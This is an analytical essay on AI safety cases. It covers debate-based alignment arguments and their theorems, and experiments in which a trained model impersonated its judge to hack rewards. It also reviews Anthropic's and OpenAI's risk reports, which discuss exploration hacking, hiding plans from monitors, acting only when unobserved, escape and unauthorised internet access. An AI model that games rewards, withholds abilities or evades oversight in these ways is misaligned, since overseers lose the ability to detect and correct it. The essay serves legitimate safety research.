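*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) uses theorems about this game as the central evidence in a safety case for an AI research agent. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues at the UK's AISI wrote the sketch mainly to find out which evidence is missing, and they don't think it is a strong argument yet.

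### How a debate narrows a question

Suppose an AI system writes a change to a program so large that a person would need days to review it. In a debate, an opposing system claims that one function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The first system defends the function by tracing its calculation. The opponent disputes a single call to a software library, and the disagreement narrows to which version of the library is installed. The judge can check that quickly without understanding the rest of the program.

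This works only if the opponent can find the flaw. In 2020 Beth Barnes described obfuscated arguments, which contain a flaw that neither debater can locate. For example, a debater claims that a huge number is prime, although it is the product of two large primes. The debater divides the possible factors into ranges and claims that each range contains none. Both debaters can use a quick test to see that the number isn't prime, so they know that at least one of those claims is false. But finding out which one would mean factoring the number, and RSA encryption relies on that being too hard to do. The honest debater loses because it can't identify a false claim.

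### What the theorems prove

The 2018 proposal included a theorem that debate can settle a very large class of problems, but the theorem assumed that the debaters had unlimited computing power. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) proved a version in which the honest debater needs only a realistic amount. One debater writes out its whole argument, the other names a single step it considers wrong, and a person checks that step. The honest debater's work grows only slightly faster than the number of steps in the argument, and this debater wins even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements stays the same however long the argument is.

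The theorem assumes that the debaters can accurately predict what a person would say about any step. It also applies only to arguments that a person could check in full, given enough time.

People also disagree with each other, so a further theorem treats each human judgement as a yes or no with some probability. It assumes that if those probabilities shift slightly, the probability of the conclusion changes by at most K times as much. The honest debater then wins at least 60% of the time, and repeating the debate raises that figure. The number of human judgements needed grows with K². With K = 1 and the constants printed in the paper, one disputed step needs about 20 million. A more careful proof might show that far fewer are enough, but even a fixed number can be too large to be useful. The researchers also checked this theorem in Lean, with different constants.

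Writing out every step is expensive. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, went back to following a single branch of the argument, with new rules meant to stop obfuscated arguments from winning:

1. One debater, the prover, divides its claim into q smaller claims.
2. The other debater, the estimator, gives a probability that each smaller claim is true.
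3. The prover picks one of these claims, bets that its probability is too high or too low, and divides that claim in turn.
4. After d rounds, a person judges the last claim.

Suppose the prover makes ten claims, one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. The estimator gives each a 90% chance of being true. If the prover bets that some claim deserves a higher probability, it gains 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 one time in ten, so on average it gains nothing.

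The main theorem compares what honest and dishonest provers can earn. A prover that knows the right answer to every claim, and whose arguments are stable, earns on average at least

1/ρ^(d+1)

whatever the estimator does. Against any prover, some estimator can limit the average earnings to

(share of questions answered correctly)/ρ^(d+1) + η,

where η is a margin that more computing can reduce. So if both debaters play almost as well as they can, the prover answers nearly all questions correctly.

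The number ρ measures stability. If each smaller claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε. Suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. Reversing the majority would take errors in a quarter of the favourable studies, so ρ is 4. In a chain of q steps that all have to be right, ρ is q. The reward for honesty is then about as small as if an opponent challenged claims at random. An unstable argument can lose even when it is correct. This makes the protocol less useful but no less safe, because it still doesn't reward false arguments.

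The theorem bounds the number of steps the estimator takes by a constant times q·2^(3q)·n·d²/η², where n is the length of the question. With five claims per round, three rounds, ρ = 4 and η equal to 1% of the honest prover's earnings, the bound is about a quadrillion steps, leaving out n and the constant. Each step may involve running the prover. The full tree would have only 125 claims at the bottom, few enough for a person to check. The bound may be far too pessimistic, but the theorem is about how the number of steps grows for much larger trees and gives no assurance at this size.

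The proof also shows that a good estimator exists without giving a practical way to find one. It builds the estimator step by step, and every step uses the true answers, which require exponential computation. The paper acknowledges that this procedure "cannot be run".

An earlier version of the main theorem was wrong because it defined stability in terms of the wrong probabilities. The flaw, like the one in OCB2, concerned the theorem's conditions. Three researchers found and fixed the error and then joined as authors, and the corrected version is dated July 2026. Buhl and colleagues had written their safety case in May 2025, expecting this protocol to supply the proof.

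### The four claims

The sketch is about an agent that does AI research inside the company that built it. It works on tasks that would take a person roughly one to three weeks, in a data centre with no outside connection. After perhaps 12 hours it sends back something like a research paper, and staff reset the data centre. The main danger that Buhl and colleagues analyse is sabotage, such as faked results. They define honesty as giving correct answers and exclude questions that involve value judgements.

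| Claim | What it requires | Status |
|---|---|---|
| The game rewards honesty | The best play gives nearly the same answers as examining every possible argument | Proved for stable arguments whose claims the prover can answer |
| | Examining every argument would give true answers | Assumed, with some theoretical support |
| | Most relevant arguments are stable | Assumed, with no evidence yet |
| | Human judges, and the model that imitates them, make few systematic errors | To be tested |
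| Training reaches good play | Good players of limited size exist | Proved, with the costs above |
| | Training has stopped improving the players | To be tested |
| | It has stopped at the best play and not short of it | Assumed, with no reliable test yet |
| Honesty persists in use | Debate training continues, with frequent enough updates | To be checked for each system |
| Some errors are tolerable | Sabotage takes more than a certain number of bad actions | To be supported by expert analysis |
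| | The agent makes fewer errors than that in one run | Calculated from the other claims |

The proof only compares debate with an imaginary examination of every argument, so the safety case also depends on that examination finding the truth. As an example of how it could fail, Buhl and colleagues describe a debater who uses a word in one sense in one branch and in another sense elsewhere. If people judge only the last claim in each branch, every branch may look fine even though the whole argument is invalid. The examination could also miss true conclusions, such as which experiment looks promising, if they rest on experience that is hard to turn into an argument.

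Random mistakes by judges should average out during training, but systematic ones won't, because training rewards debaters for exploiting them. So the safety case depends on an untested assumption about judges, whereas the assumption behind a security reduction has usually survived years of attacks.

### When the attacker is the model itself

A developer can see that further training no longer improves the debaters. That could mean they have reached the best play, or that they are avoiding some good strategies so that training won't reinforce them, which researchers call exploration hacking. A model might, for example, withhold a strong counterargument throughout training to keep people from learning about it.

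Buhl and colleagues suggest, as one test, freezing the prover and training the estimator further against it. If the prover's reward doesn't fall much, that is evidence that the prover has no weakness left to exploit. As with any failed attack, the strength of the evidence depends on how hard the attacker tried. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a determined estimator would expose a dishonest prover 80% of the time, but that there is a 90% chance that the estimator, trained from the same model, also holds back. The attack then fails against a dishonest prover 92% of the time, so finding nothing multiplies the odds of dishonesty by 0.92 at best, which is hardly any evidence of honesty.

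Buhl and colleagues list other ideas, none of which is a finished method. Developers could sample many answers from a weaker model they trust to estimate how much improvement the stronger model should have found. They could also build models that deliberately avoid exploring and use them as positive controls for their tests. Buhl and colleagues expect that new ways of reading a model's internals will be necessary, since a model that recognises tests can defeat those that examine only its behaviour.

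They are optimistic partly because the question is better defined than whether a model is scheming. A tester only has to show that the model isn't passing up substantial rewards. This helps only if the rewards are right, because a model that readily explores ways to fool the judge isn't passing up rewards either.

### Why one error must do little harm

The theorem limits how often the system is wrong, but not which questions it gets wrong. Buhl and colleagues therefore assume that every remaining error does the worst damage possible, and restrict the safety case to uses where a few such errors can't cause a disaster. Developers keep training the agent by debate while it is in use, which should correct bad behaviour before much harm accumulates, but the correction would come too late if a single action could be catastrophic.

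Even in a low-stakes setting, a bound on the average error rate doesn't by itself rule out sabotage. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions per run, 0.1% of them bad on average, and sabotage takes 50 bad actions. The average is ten per run. If the errors are independent, a run with 50 almost never happens. But if the agent behaves perfectly in most runs and concentrates its errors in the others, it could reach 50 in one run out of five without raising the average. Continued training, repeated debates about the final paper and resetting the data centre all make this harder.

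Buhl and colleagues call their type of argument an "asymptotic guarantee", meaning that high performance in training implies approximate alignment. The guarantee doesn't cover how much training is enough, whether ordinary training methods ever reach that performance, or how the model would behave in new situations without further training. UK AISI's research agenda treats such guarantees as one part of a safety case, alongside tests of behaviour and evidence from inside the model.

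Some of the paper's ideas for handling high-stakes uses are tentative. One is to debate many candidate actions before the agent takes any of them. Another is that people's errors may be rarest where the harm would be greatest, which is plausible for obvious harm but less so for subtle sabotage.

### Experiments with human and AI judges

Experiments in 2024 gave mixed results. Khan and colleagues found that debate helped weaker judges when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see. Kenton and colleagues found that when nothing was hidden from the judge, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer directly. The safety case needs debate to work in the second situation too, because a superhuman system may surpass the judge in skill, not just in access to documents.

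Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran experiments with 507 people. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of questions about ten little-known scientific and technological developments. Judges chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate with three turns per side, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single AI adviser argued for an assigned answer instead, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

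The improvement is encouraging, but judges were still wrong on 42% of questions, when guessing would be wrong on half, and the safety case needs far better accuracy. Groups that used weighted voting did better, with 65.3% accuracy. The reported benefit on related questions, an increase from 50.6% to 58.4%, was not statistically significant. The judges read these short debates in full, so the results don't show how well people would judge the one small claim left at the end of a longer debate.

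Debate did not reliably help AI judges. In one setting, it raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that was not quite statistically significant. This matters because developers would use a model to imitate human judges during most of the training.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested debate as a training method, which is closer to its role in the safety case. They trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems, using a weaker model as the judge. Without an opponent, the model learned to exploit the judge's mistakes, and its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions included text that impersonated the judge or the critic.

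In the debate version, the same model also played a critic that earned points when the judge rejected a solution. Peak accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% for training with the correct answers. Accuracy also stayed near its peak, which is more useful than the higher peak itself because, on questions without known answers, a developer can't tell when accuracy has started to fall and so doesn't know when to stop training.

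This result depended on limiting the critic to 150 words. Without a limit, the critic won almost every debate by writing at length, and Kenton and colleagues think that debate training probably leads debaters to exploit the judge by default. Against an even weaker judge, the critic invented quotations. Letting the first debater reply in an extra round made up for much of the judge's weakness.

They also instructed the model to give wrong answers, and training overcame the instruction. That is some evidence that rewards can override bad behaviour, but Kenton and colleagues call the test relatively mild. A model that follows a bad instruction isn't necessarily trying to resist training, whereas a model that holds back would be.

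Other experiments from 2026 found limits to debate. According to Kenton and colleagues, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) found that debate without training helps only if the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. In a study by Wells and colleagues, debate training improved accuracy in mathematics, but the critic learned to win with false objections.

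The protocol behind the safety case has performed worst so far. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained a prover and an estimator on questions about long texts. The estimator's accuracy stayed at around 60%, the prover's rewards were mostly negative or near zero, and the smaller claims the prover made often had little to do with the claim they were meant to support. Guan and Hou attribute this to a basic mismatch between good incentives and what models can learn in training, and say the problem isn't just scale. Their evidence doesn't establish this, because most runs used a model with one billion parameters, the largest had eight billion, and the debates were shallow. The models never learned to play, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether good play is honest, but it does show that a theorem about the best play doesn't help models learn it.

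### Open problems and objections

Buhl and colleagues name five areas for further work:

- Debate protocols that are efficient, defeat obfuscated arguments, need no stability assumption, catch shifting definitions and limit the effect of human bias.
- Experiments on whether training reaches the best play, how often obfuscated arguments occur and where human judges go wrong.
- Methods to detect and prevent exploration hacking.
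- Ways to extend the argument to high-stakes uses.
- A better account of how far honest answers lead to safe actions.

The prover-estimator theorem made progress on obfuscated arguments, but perhaps less than its title suggests. In a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's forum post *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Barnes praised the formal work but did not think it should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. Debaters don't gain from using such arguments under the protocol, partly because it also rejects honest arguments that are too delicate to distinguish from them. If most useful research arguments are that delicate, the protocol will be safe but of little use.

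In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) object to the assumption that two equally able models will compete and that one will tell the truth. They prove that a single untrusted model can convince a judge if the conclusion would still hold when a small share of the human judgements behind it were wrong. The judge can then check a random sample of those judgements. If about 300 are sampled and all are correct, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that fewer than 1% are wrong, although the full method also has to verify that the model asked the right questions. Their condition is close to stability, which suggests that redundancy in the argument may matter as much as competition between debaters. No such method works in general when a conclusion depends on every judgement being right.

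The safety engineers object to the form of the argument. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises alignment safety cases for justifying a finished system, whereas established industries use a safety case throughout development to find and reduce hazards. The debate sketch is partly an exception, since it guided the choice of research projects before any such system existed. But it details only the sabotage threat, and leaves malicious code and the agent's escape from the data centre to similar arguments that nobody has written.

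In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael, who has run several debate experiments, disagrees with people who argue that a truthful model would solve alignment because one could simply ask it what to do. Even an honest agent, as the sketch defines it, gives correct answers to questions within a limited field, and somebody still has to ask the right questions and decide what to do with the answers.

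## What AI developers' published safety arguments rest on

The debate sketch was about a system nobody had built, but since October 2025 Anthropic has published safety arguments about models it runs. These arguments rest mostly on null results, supported by limits on what the models can access and by the judgement of the company's staff.

### From "very low" to "low"

In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) assessed the risk that the company's models might act on their own initiative in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe, and called it "very low, but not fully negligible". According to the *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, the conclusion was about Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 and was also meant to apply to future models within a stated scope. Tests of one model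 are weak evidence about the next unless somebody also shows that the two are alike.

Anthropic's February 2026 *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 set out the argument in numbered claims. The report claimed that experience with earlier models gave little reason to expect dangerous goals, and that an alignment assessment had found none. It also claimed that the model was unable to undermine that assessment, partly because the model was unreliable on complex tasks. Without this last claim, the assessment would be much weaker evidence that the model had no dangerous goals.

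Anthropic published its *Alignment Risk Update* on Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. Three days later, the company clarified that red-teamers had attacked one key component of its monitoring system, not the whole system. Similarly, the theorems about Wi-Fi covered only parts of a system that people relied on as a whole.

In August Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, as Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026) reported. A later system card attributes the change to Anthropic's "increased uncertainty" after those incidents. The rating was still "low" for Claude Opus 5.5 in September and for Mythos 5.2 in November. For Opus 5.5, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) referred readers back to the August argument. Mowshowitz, who reviews such documents in detail, says the company gathers a lot of data on each new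 model and then decides by "vibes", but that its decisions are usually good.

### Eight claims about misalignment

The August argument covers Mythos 5 and an internal model called Model 2. It lists eight ways a misaligned model could do catastrophic damage, such as sabotaging safety research, poisoning the training data of later models or escaping with a copy of itself. It then divides misalignment into three kinds. Some is already known. The rest is unknown, and is either pervasive, meaning that it would appear in a broad range of situations, or limited to particular contexts. For each kind,

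risk = probability that it exists × expected harm if it does × share of that harm nobody prevents.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, calls these steps accounting identities. They are true by definition and are the only part of the argument as certain as a proof, but they help only if somebody can estimate the factors. The table lists Anthropic's eight claims, slightly shortened, and what each mainly relies on.

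| Claim | Main support |
|---|---|
| 1. Models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities | Null results: in tests, models were bad at hiding things |
| 2. Expected harm from known misalignment is low | Judgement about misbehaviour already seen |
| 3. Unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely | Null results, and judgement about training |
| 4. Expected harm from unknown severe context-dependent misalignment is low | The same, with less confidence, and limits on the models' abilities |
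| 5. Catastrophic harm from known or context-dependent misalignment is likely to be mitigated | Monitoring, and limits on access |
| 6. Catastrophic harm from unknown pervasive misalignment is somewhat likely to be mitigated | Judgement |
| 7. Threat modelling is sufficient | Judgement |
| 8. Risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low | Judgement about difficulty and motive |

Claim 1 matters most, and Anthropic accepts that many of the other claims would fail if it were false. It concerns covert capabilities, which are abilities to get around the oversight Anthropic relies on, for example by planning something without mentioning it in written reasoning. The evidence is that the models do this badly when tested. But a model that was good at hiding things could also hide that ability, which Anthropic lists among its limitations. Mowshowitz thinks the claim is probably true for now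 but will become less so.

Four arguments support Claim 3. The first is that earlier models trained in similar ways showed no severe pervasive misalignment. The second is that when researchers deliberately trained models to be misaligned, the results were not subtle, which makes these models a kind of positive control. The third is that the training of Mythos 5 and Model 2 was unlikely to produce such misalignment unnoticed, and the fourth is that the alignment assessment would probably have found it. These arguments overlap, because if models can hide misalignment, the clean record of earlier models is as doubtful as the clean assessment of the new ones.

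For Claim 4, Anthropic offers weaker versions of the same arguments and adds that current models can't yet do everything a successful attack would require. Mowshowitz objects to treating context-dependent misalignment as less dangerous, because a model could be misaligned only when it is confident that nobody is testing it.

Claim 5 rests on three assumptions: a model that attempts something harmful will probably try more than once, many of the attempts will happen where Anthropic is monitoring, and the company will detect at least one and respond. If the attempts are independent, even a 20% chance of catching each one gives an 89% chance of catching at least one in ten. But if the model acts only when it correctly believes that nobody is watching, ten attempts are no easier to catch than one. Repetition also gives little protection against an escape, because the model has to succeed only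 once.

Mowshowitz doubts that dangerous behaviour would stand out from the misbehaviour that Anthropic already sees and tolerates, and points out that the company did not notice its models breaking into real systems during tests until events at OpenAI prompted it to go back through the records. This is a real case in which harmful actions went unnoticed, though it doesn't directly measure the monitoring in Claim 5, which is mostly about internal use.

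The objection to Claim 6 is harder to answer. If pervasive misalignment exists and nobody knows about it, it has already escaped the tests, so monitoring should be less likely than usual to catch it. Anthropic claims only that mitigation is "somewhat likely", and relies more on Claim 3 to show that the situation won't arise.

The case for Claim 7 is that Anthropic's staff thought hard about what could go wrong and found eight pathways, each of which they could answer. Mowshowitz replies that this would be convincing only if the eight pathways were like a held-out test set, made up of dangers the company had not prepared for. Researchers who built defences for image classifiers had the same problem when they tested them against attacks they already had in mind.

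Taken at face value, the claims imply that the risk from the eight pathways is very low. Anthropic rated the risk "low" instead because it had become less sure of its reasoning. The adjustment seems sensible, but Anthropic did not derive it from a calculation.

### Why inability arguments wear out

Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, sort arguments that an AI system won't cause a catastrophe into four types:

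- Inability: the system couldn't do it, even without restrictions.
- Control: it couldn't do it with the existing safeguards in place.
- Trustworthiness: it could do it, but it won't.
- Deference: AI advisers at least as credible as human experts judge the system to be safe.

They expect developers to move down this list as systems become more powerful. Formal certification is one of their examples of a trustworthiness argument. None of the examples they rate gets full marks for practicality, strength and usefulness with very powerful systems.

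An inability argument claims that a model lacks the ability to cause a catastrophe, and most of its evidence depends on how good the testers are. A red team works out how somebody could use the model to cause a catastrophe, then designs simpler proxy tasks that anyone carrying out those plans would have to be able to do. Developers train the model on worked examples of the tasks. If it still fails, they conclude that it couldn't carry out the plans either. This assumes that the training reliably brings out whatever ability the model has, and that the red team is about as good at finding dangerous plans as real attackers are. Clymer and colleagues think the second assumption is hard to justify, partly because users can combine a model with other software in ways that no tester has tried.

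When developers say a model can't do something, they often mean that they couldn't get it to do it. As models improve, they pass the proxy tasks, and developers need harder ones, which take longer to run and are more difficult to grade. Anthropic reached this point in early 2026 when it assessed whether Opus 4.6 could automate AI research. Because the model had saturated most of the relevant tests, the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, according to METR. The employees knew the work well, but their opinions are a poor substitute for a test that the model fails.

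By autumn the conclusion was also in dispute. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, which is roughly a doubling of the pace of progress because of AI. Mowshowitz cites a METR estimate that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. With the best estimate so close to the threshold, an argument that the models are not capable enough to be dangerous provides little support for a safety claim.

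The other claims in the argument about misalignment depend on Claim 1, which is an inability argument. The argument as a whole looks like a trustworthiness argument because its conclusion is that the models probably don't have dangerous aims. If Clymer and colleagues are right about the order in which arguments stop working, better tests of the models' aims won't be enough once the models get good at hiding things.

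Developers could strengthen Claim 1 by training a copy of the model to hide from the monitor as well as it can. Success at hiding can be measured, so the method that restored the sandbaggers' abilities might work here too. If the copy still failed after serious training, that would be better evidence than the failure of a model that had not been trained to hide.

The August report also includes a review by Claude, which is a small step towards deference. Mowshowitz notes that Claude raised a reasonable concern about whether training had fitted the models to the alignment assessment. The criticism is useful whoever makes it, because people can check it. An endorsement from Claude would be worth less, since the argument is supposed to establish that Claude is trustworthy.

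### Combining confidence

Suppose a conclusion requires eight claims to be true, and each has a 5% chance of being false. The chance that at least one is false is at most the sum of those chances, 40%, so the conclusion is at least 60% likely to hold. This bound applies however the claims depend on each other. If they are independent, the figure is 66%.

Combining backups is more dangerous. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has a 10% chance of being seriously misaligned. An alignment assessment and monitoring would each miss the problem 20% of the time, and a safe model always passes both. If the two miss independently, a misaligned model gets past both 4% of the time. Two clean results then lower the probability of misalignment from 10% to 0.4%.

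Now suppose that both methods rely on reading what the model writes, and that 15% of misaligned models can keep their plans out of it. Those models get past both methods. The other 85% get past each method about 6% of the time, independently, so each method alone still misses 20% of misaligned models. Together, though, the two methods miss about 15%, and the probability of misalignment after two clean results is 1.7%, almost four times the earlier figure. The assessment alone would have lowered it to 2.2%, so the monitoring added very little. Adding more methods with the same blind spot, however many, could lower it only to about 1.6%.

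Developers can't detect a shared blind spot by testing each method separately on positive controls, because each method misses 20% of them whether or not the blind spot exists. They have to put the same control models through both methods and count how many get past both. If the misses were independent, about 4 in 100 would get past both. If the count is about 15 in 100, the methods share a blind spot.

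Stephen Barrett and colleagues tried to quantify confidence in a whole argument in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), using an inability argument about misuse for cyberattacks as their example. They found this hard, though the attempt helped to improve the argument. Anthropic mostly uses words such as "unlikely" and "somewhat likely", which avoids false precision but makes it impossible to calculate what the claims imply together.

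### OpenAI's safety cases

Safeguards that work in different ways are less likely to share a blind spot. Removing a model's internet connection, for example, stops it from sending anything over the internet even if it can hide its intentions. After a research model gained limited internet access in September 2026, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published that November, says that frontier training now runs with no live internet access, and that a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

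Limits of this kind resemble the assumptions of a proof. If they hold, some attacks are impossible whatever the model tries, but somebody has to check that they hold. In Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, a configuration mistake left internet access available when it was supposed to be blocked. OpenAI has its strongest models continually test the containment, which is much better than assuming that it works. But a model testing its own containment might hold back, as might the estimator in the debate sketch. A failure to get out would therefore be stronger evidence if OpenAI also planted some known weaknesses and counted how many the models reported.

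OpenAI now requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. It has also introduced safety cases. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published in September, calls them an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it will be difficult to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. It says that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. Most proposals concern deployment, so this one would move the decision earlier. OpenAI's documents mainly describe procedures, whereas Anthropic's reports defend a conclusion about particular models and so give critics more to dispute.

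### What the law asks for

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must summarise their risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. They must also send the state a summary of their assessments of risks from internal use. The act forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk but lets developers choose what kind of evidence to collect.

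The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way to show compliance with the AI Act. Developers who sign it must justify why a model's risks are acceptable and describe the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would stop holding. Their tests should minimise the danger of underestimating what a model can do, including when the model deceives the testers. The code's examples of suitable methods include benchmarks, red-teaming and models with deliberately created faults.

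OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how its practices fit both sets of rules. OpenAI says the framework covers its released models and, in some cases, models it uses only internally, where the concern is that a model might get around oversight.

Neither the act nor the code distinguishes a formal guarantee from a test that found no failures, so a developer could submit a proof about its containment software and a clean red-team report under the same heading. The code comes closer because its testing rules address the main reason a clean result can mislead. Requiring developers to report how often each test misses a known failure would be a modest addition, and regulators would learn much more from that than from another clean result.

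### The dispute over safety cases

The safety engineers who criticised safety cases for justifying a finished system also object that the justification is usually a null result. They argue that aircraft are safe because of engineers' earlier decisions, "not because when planes are tested they do not crash". *Clear, Compelling Arguments* points out that one published example goes directly from evidence to the claim that a system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack, without an argument that connects the two. The engineers warn of "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a form that somebody fills in to approve a decision already made.

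The way developers build a model should count as evidence. Mowshowitz lists several mistakes that Anthropic disclosed in August, including unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources, and training that put pressure on the models' written reasoning. That pressure can teach a model to write what a grader wants to see, which weakens any monitoring that relies on the reasoning. A safety argument maintained from the start of development might have identified these hazards in advance. The comparison with aircraft is limited, though, because engineers can calculate from a wing's design the load at which it will fail, while AI developers can't work out a model's aims from its training. They would still need tests, even with a careful record of every decision.

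Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argued on the forum LessWrong in 2025 that companies are unlikely to produce high-assurance safety cases if powerful AI arrives soon. The hardest part is scheming, in which a model secretly works towards its own goals. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* reports that Greenblatt also worries about the "epistemic effects" of safety cases and would prefer developers to concentrate on collecting evidence. The worry is reasonable, because a team assigned to argue that a model is safe has a motive to stop looking for problems once the argument seems good enough. His forecast fits the record so far, since Anthropic's own wording falls well short of high assurance and OpenAI describes safety cases as something to aim for.

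Defenders of these arguments reply that one with known gaps is better than none. Mowshowitz was sceptical of the risk reports at first but changed position because they revealed a lot that Anthropic didn't have to publish, some of it alarming. Readers can also see that the argument about misalignment depends on Claim 1, so they know which new evidence should change their minds. Clymer and colleagues would also have auditors keep investigating after deployment, with the power to withdraw approval if the argument stops holding.

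These benefits depend on what outsiders can see. METR (2026) had an unredacted version of the Opus 4.6 report. For the August report, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had only the company's internal text, and they call their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* "relatively lightweight". A reviewer with only that text can find a bad inference but not a transcript that the company overlooked. Anthropic could also have vetoed the review, though it removed nothing and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

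Wider access has already helped to expose the fourth hacking incident. Anthropic's first scan missed it, and the company found the transcripts while collecting material to share with METR. METR then had extensive non-public data for its November review of automated research. That month, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that METR, Apollo Research and two other organisations would work inside the company to evaluate its models, safeguards and monitoring.
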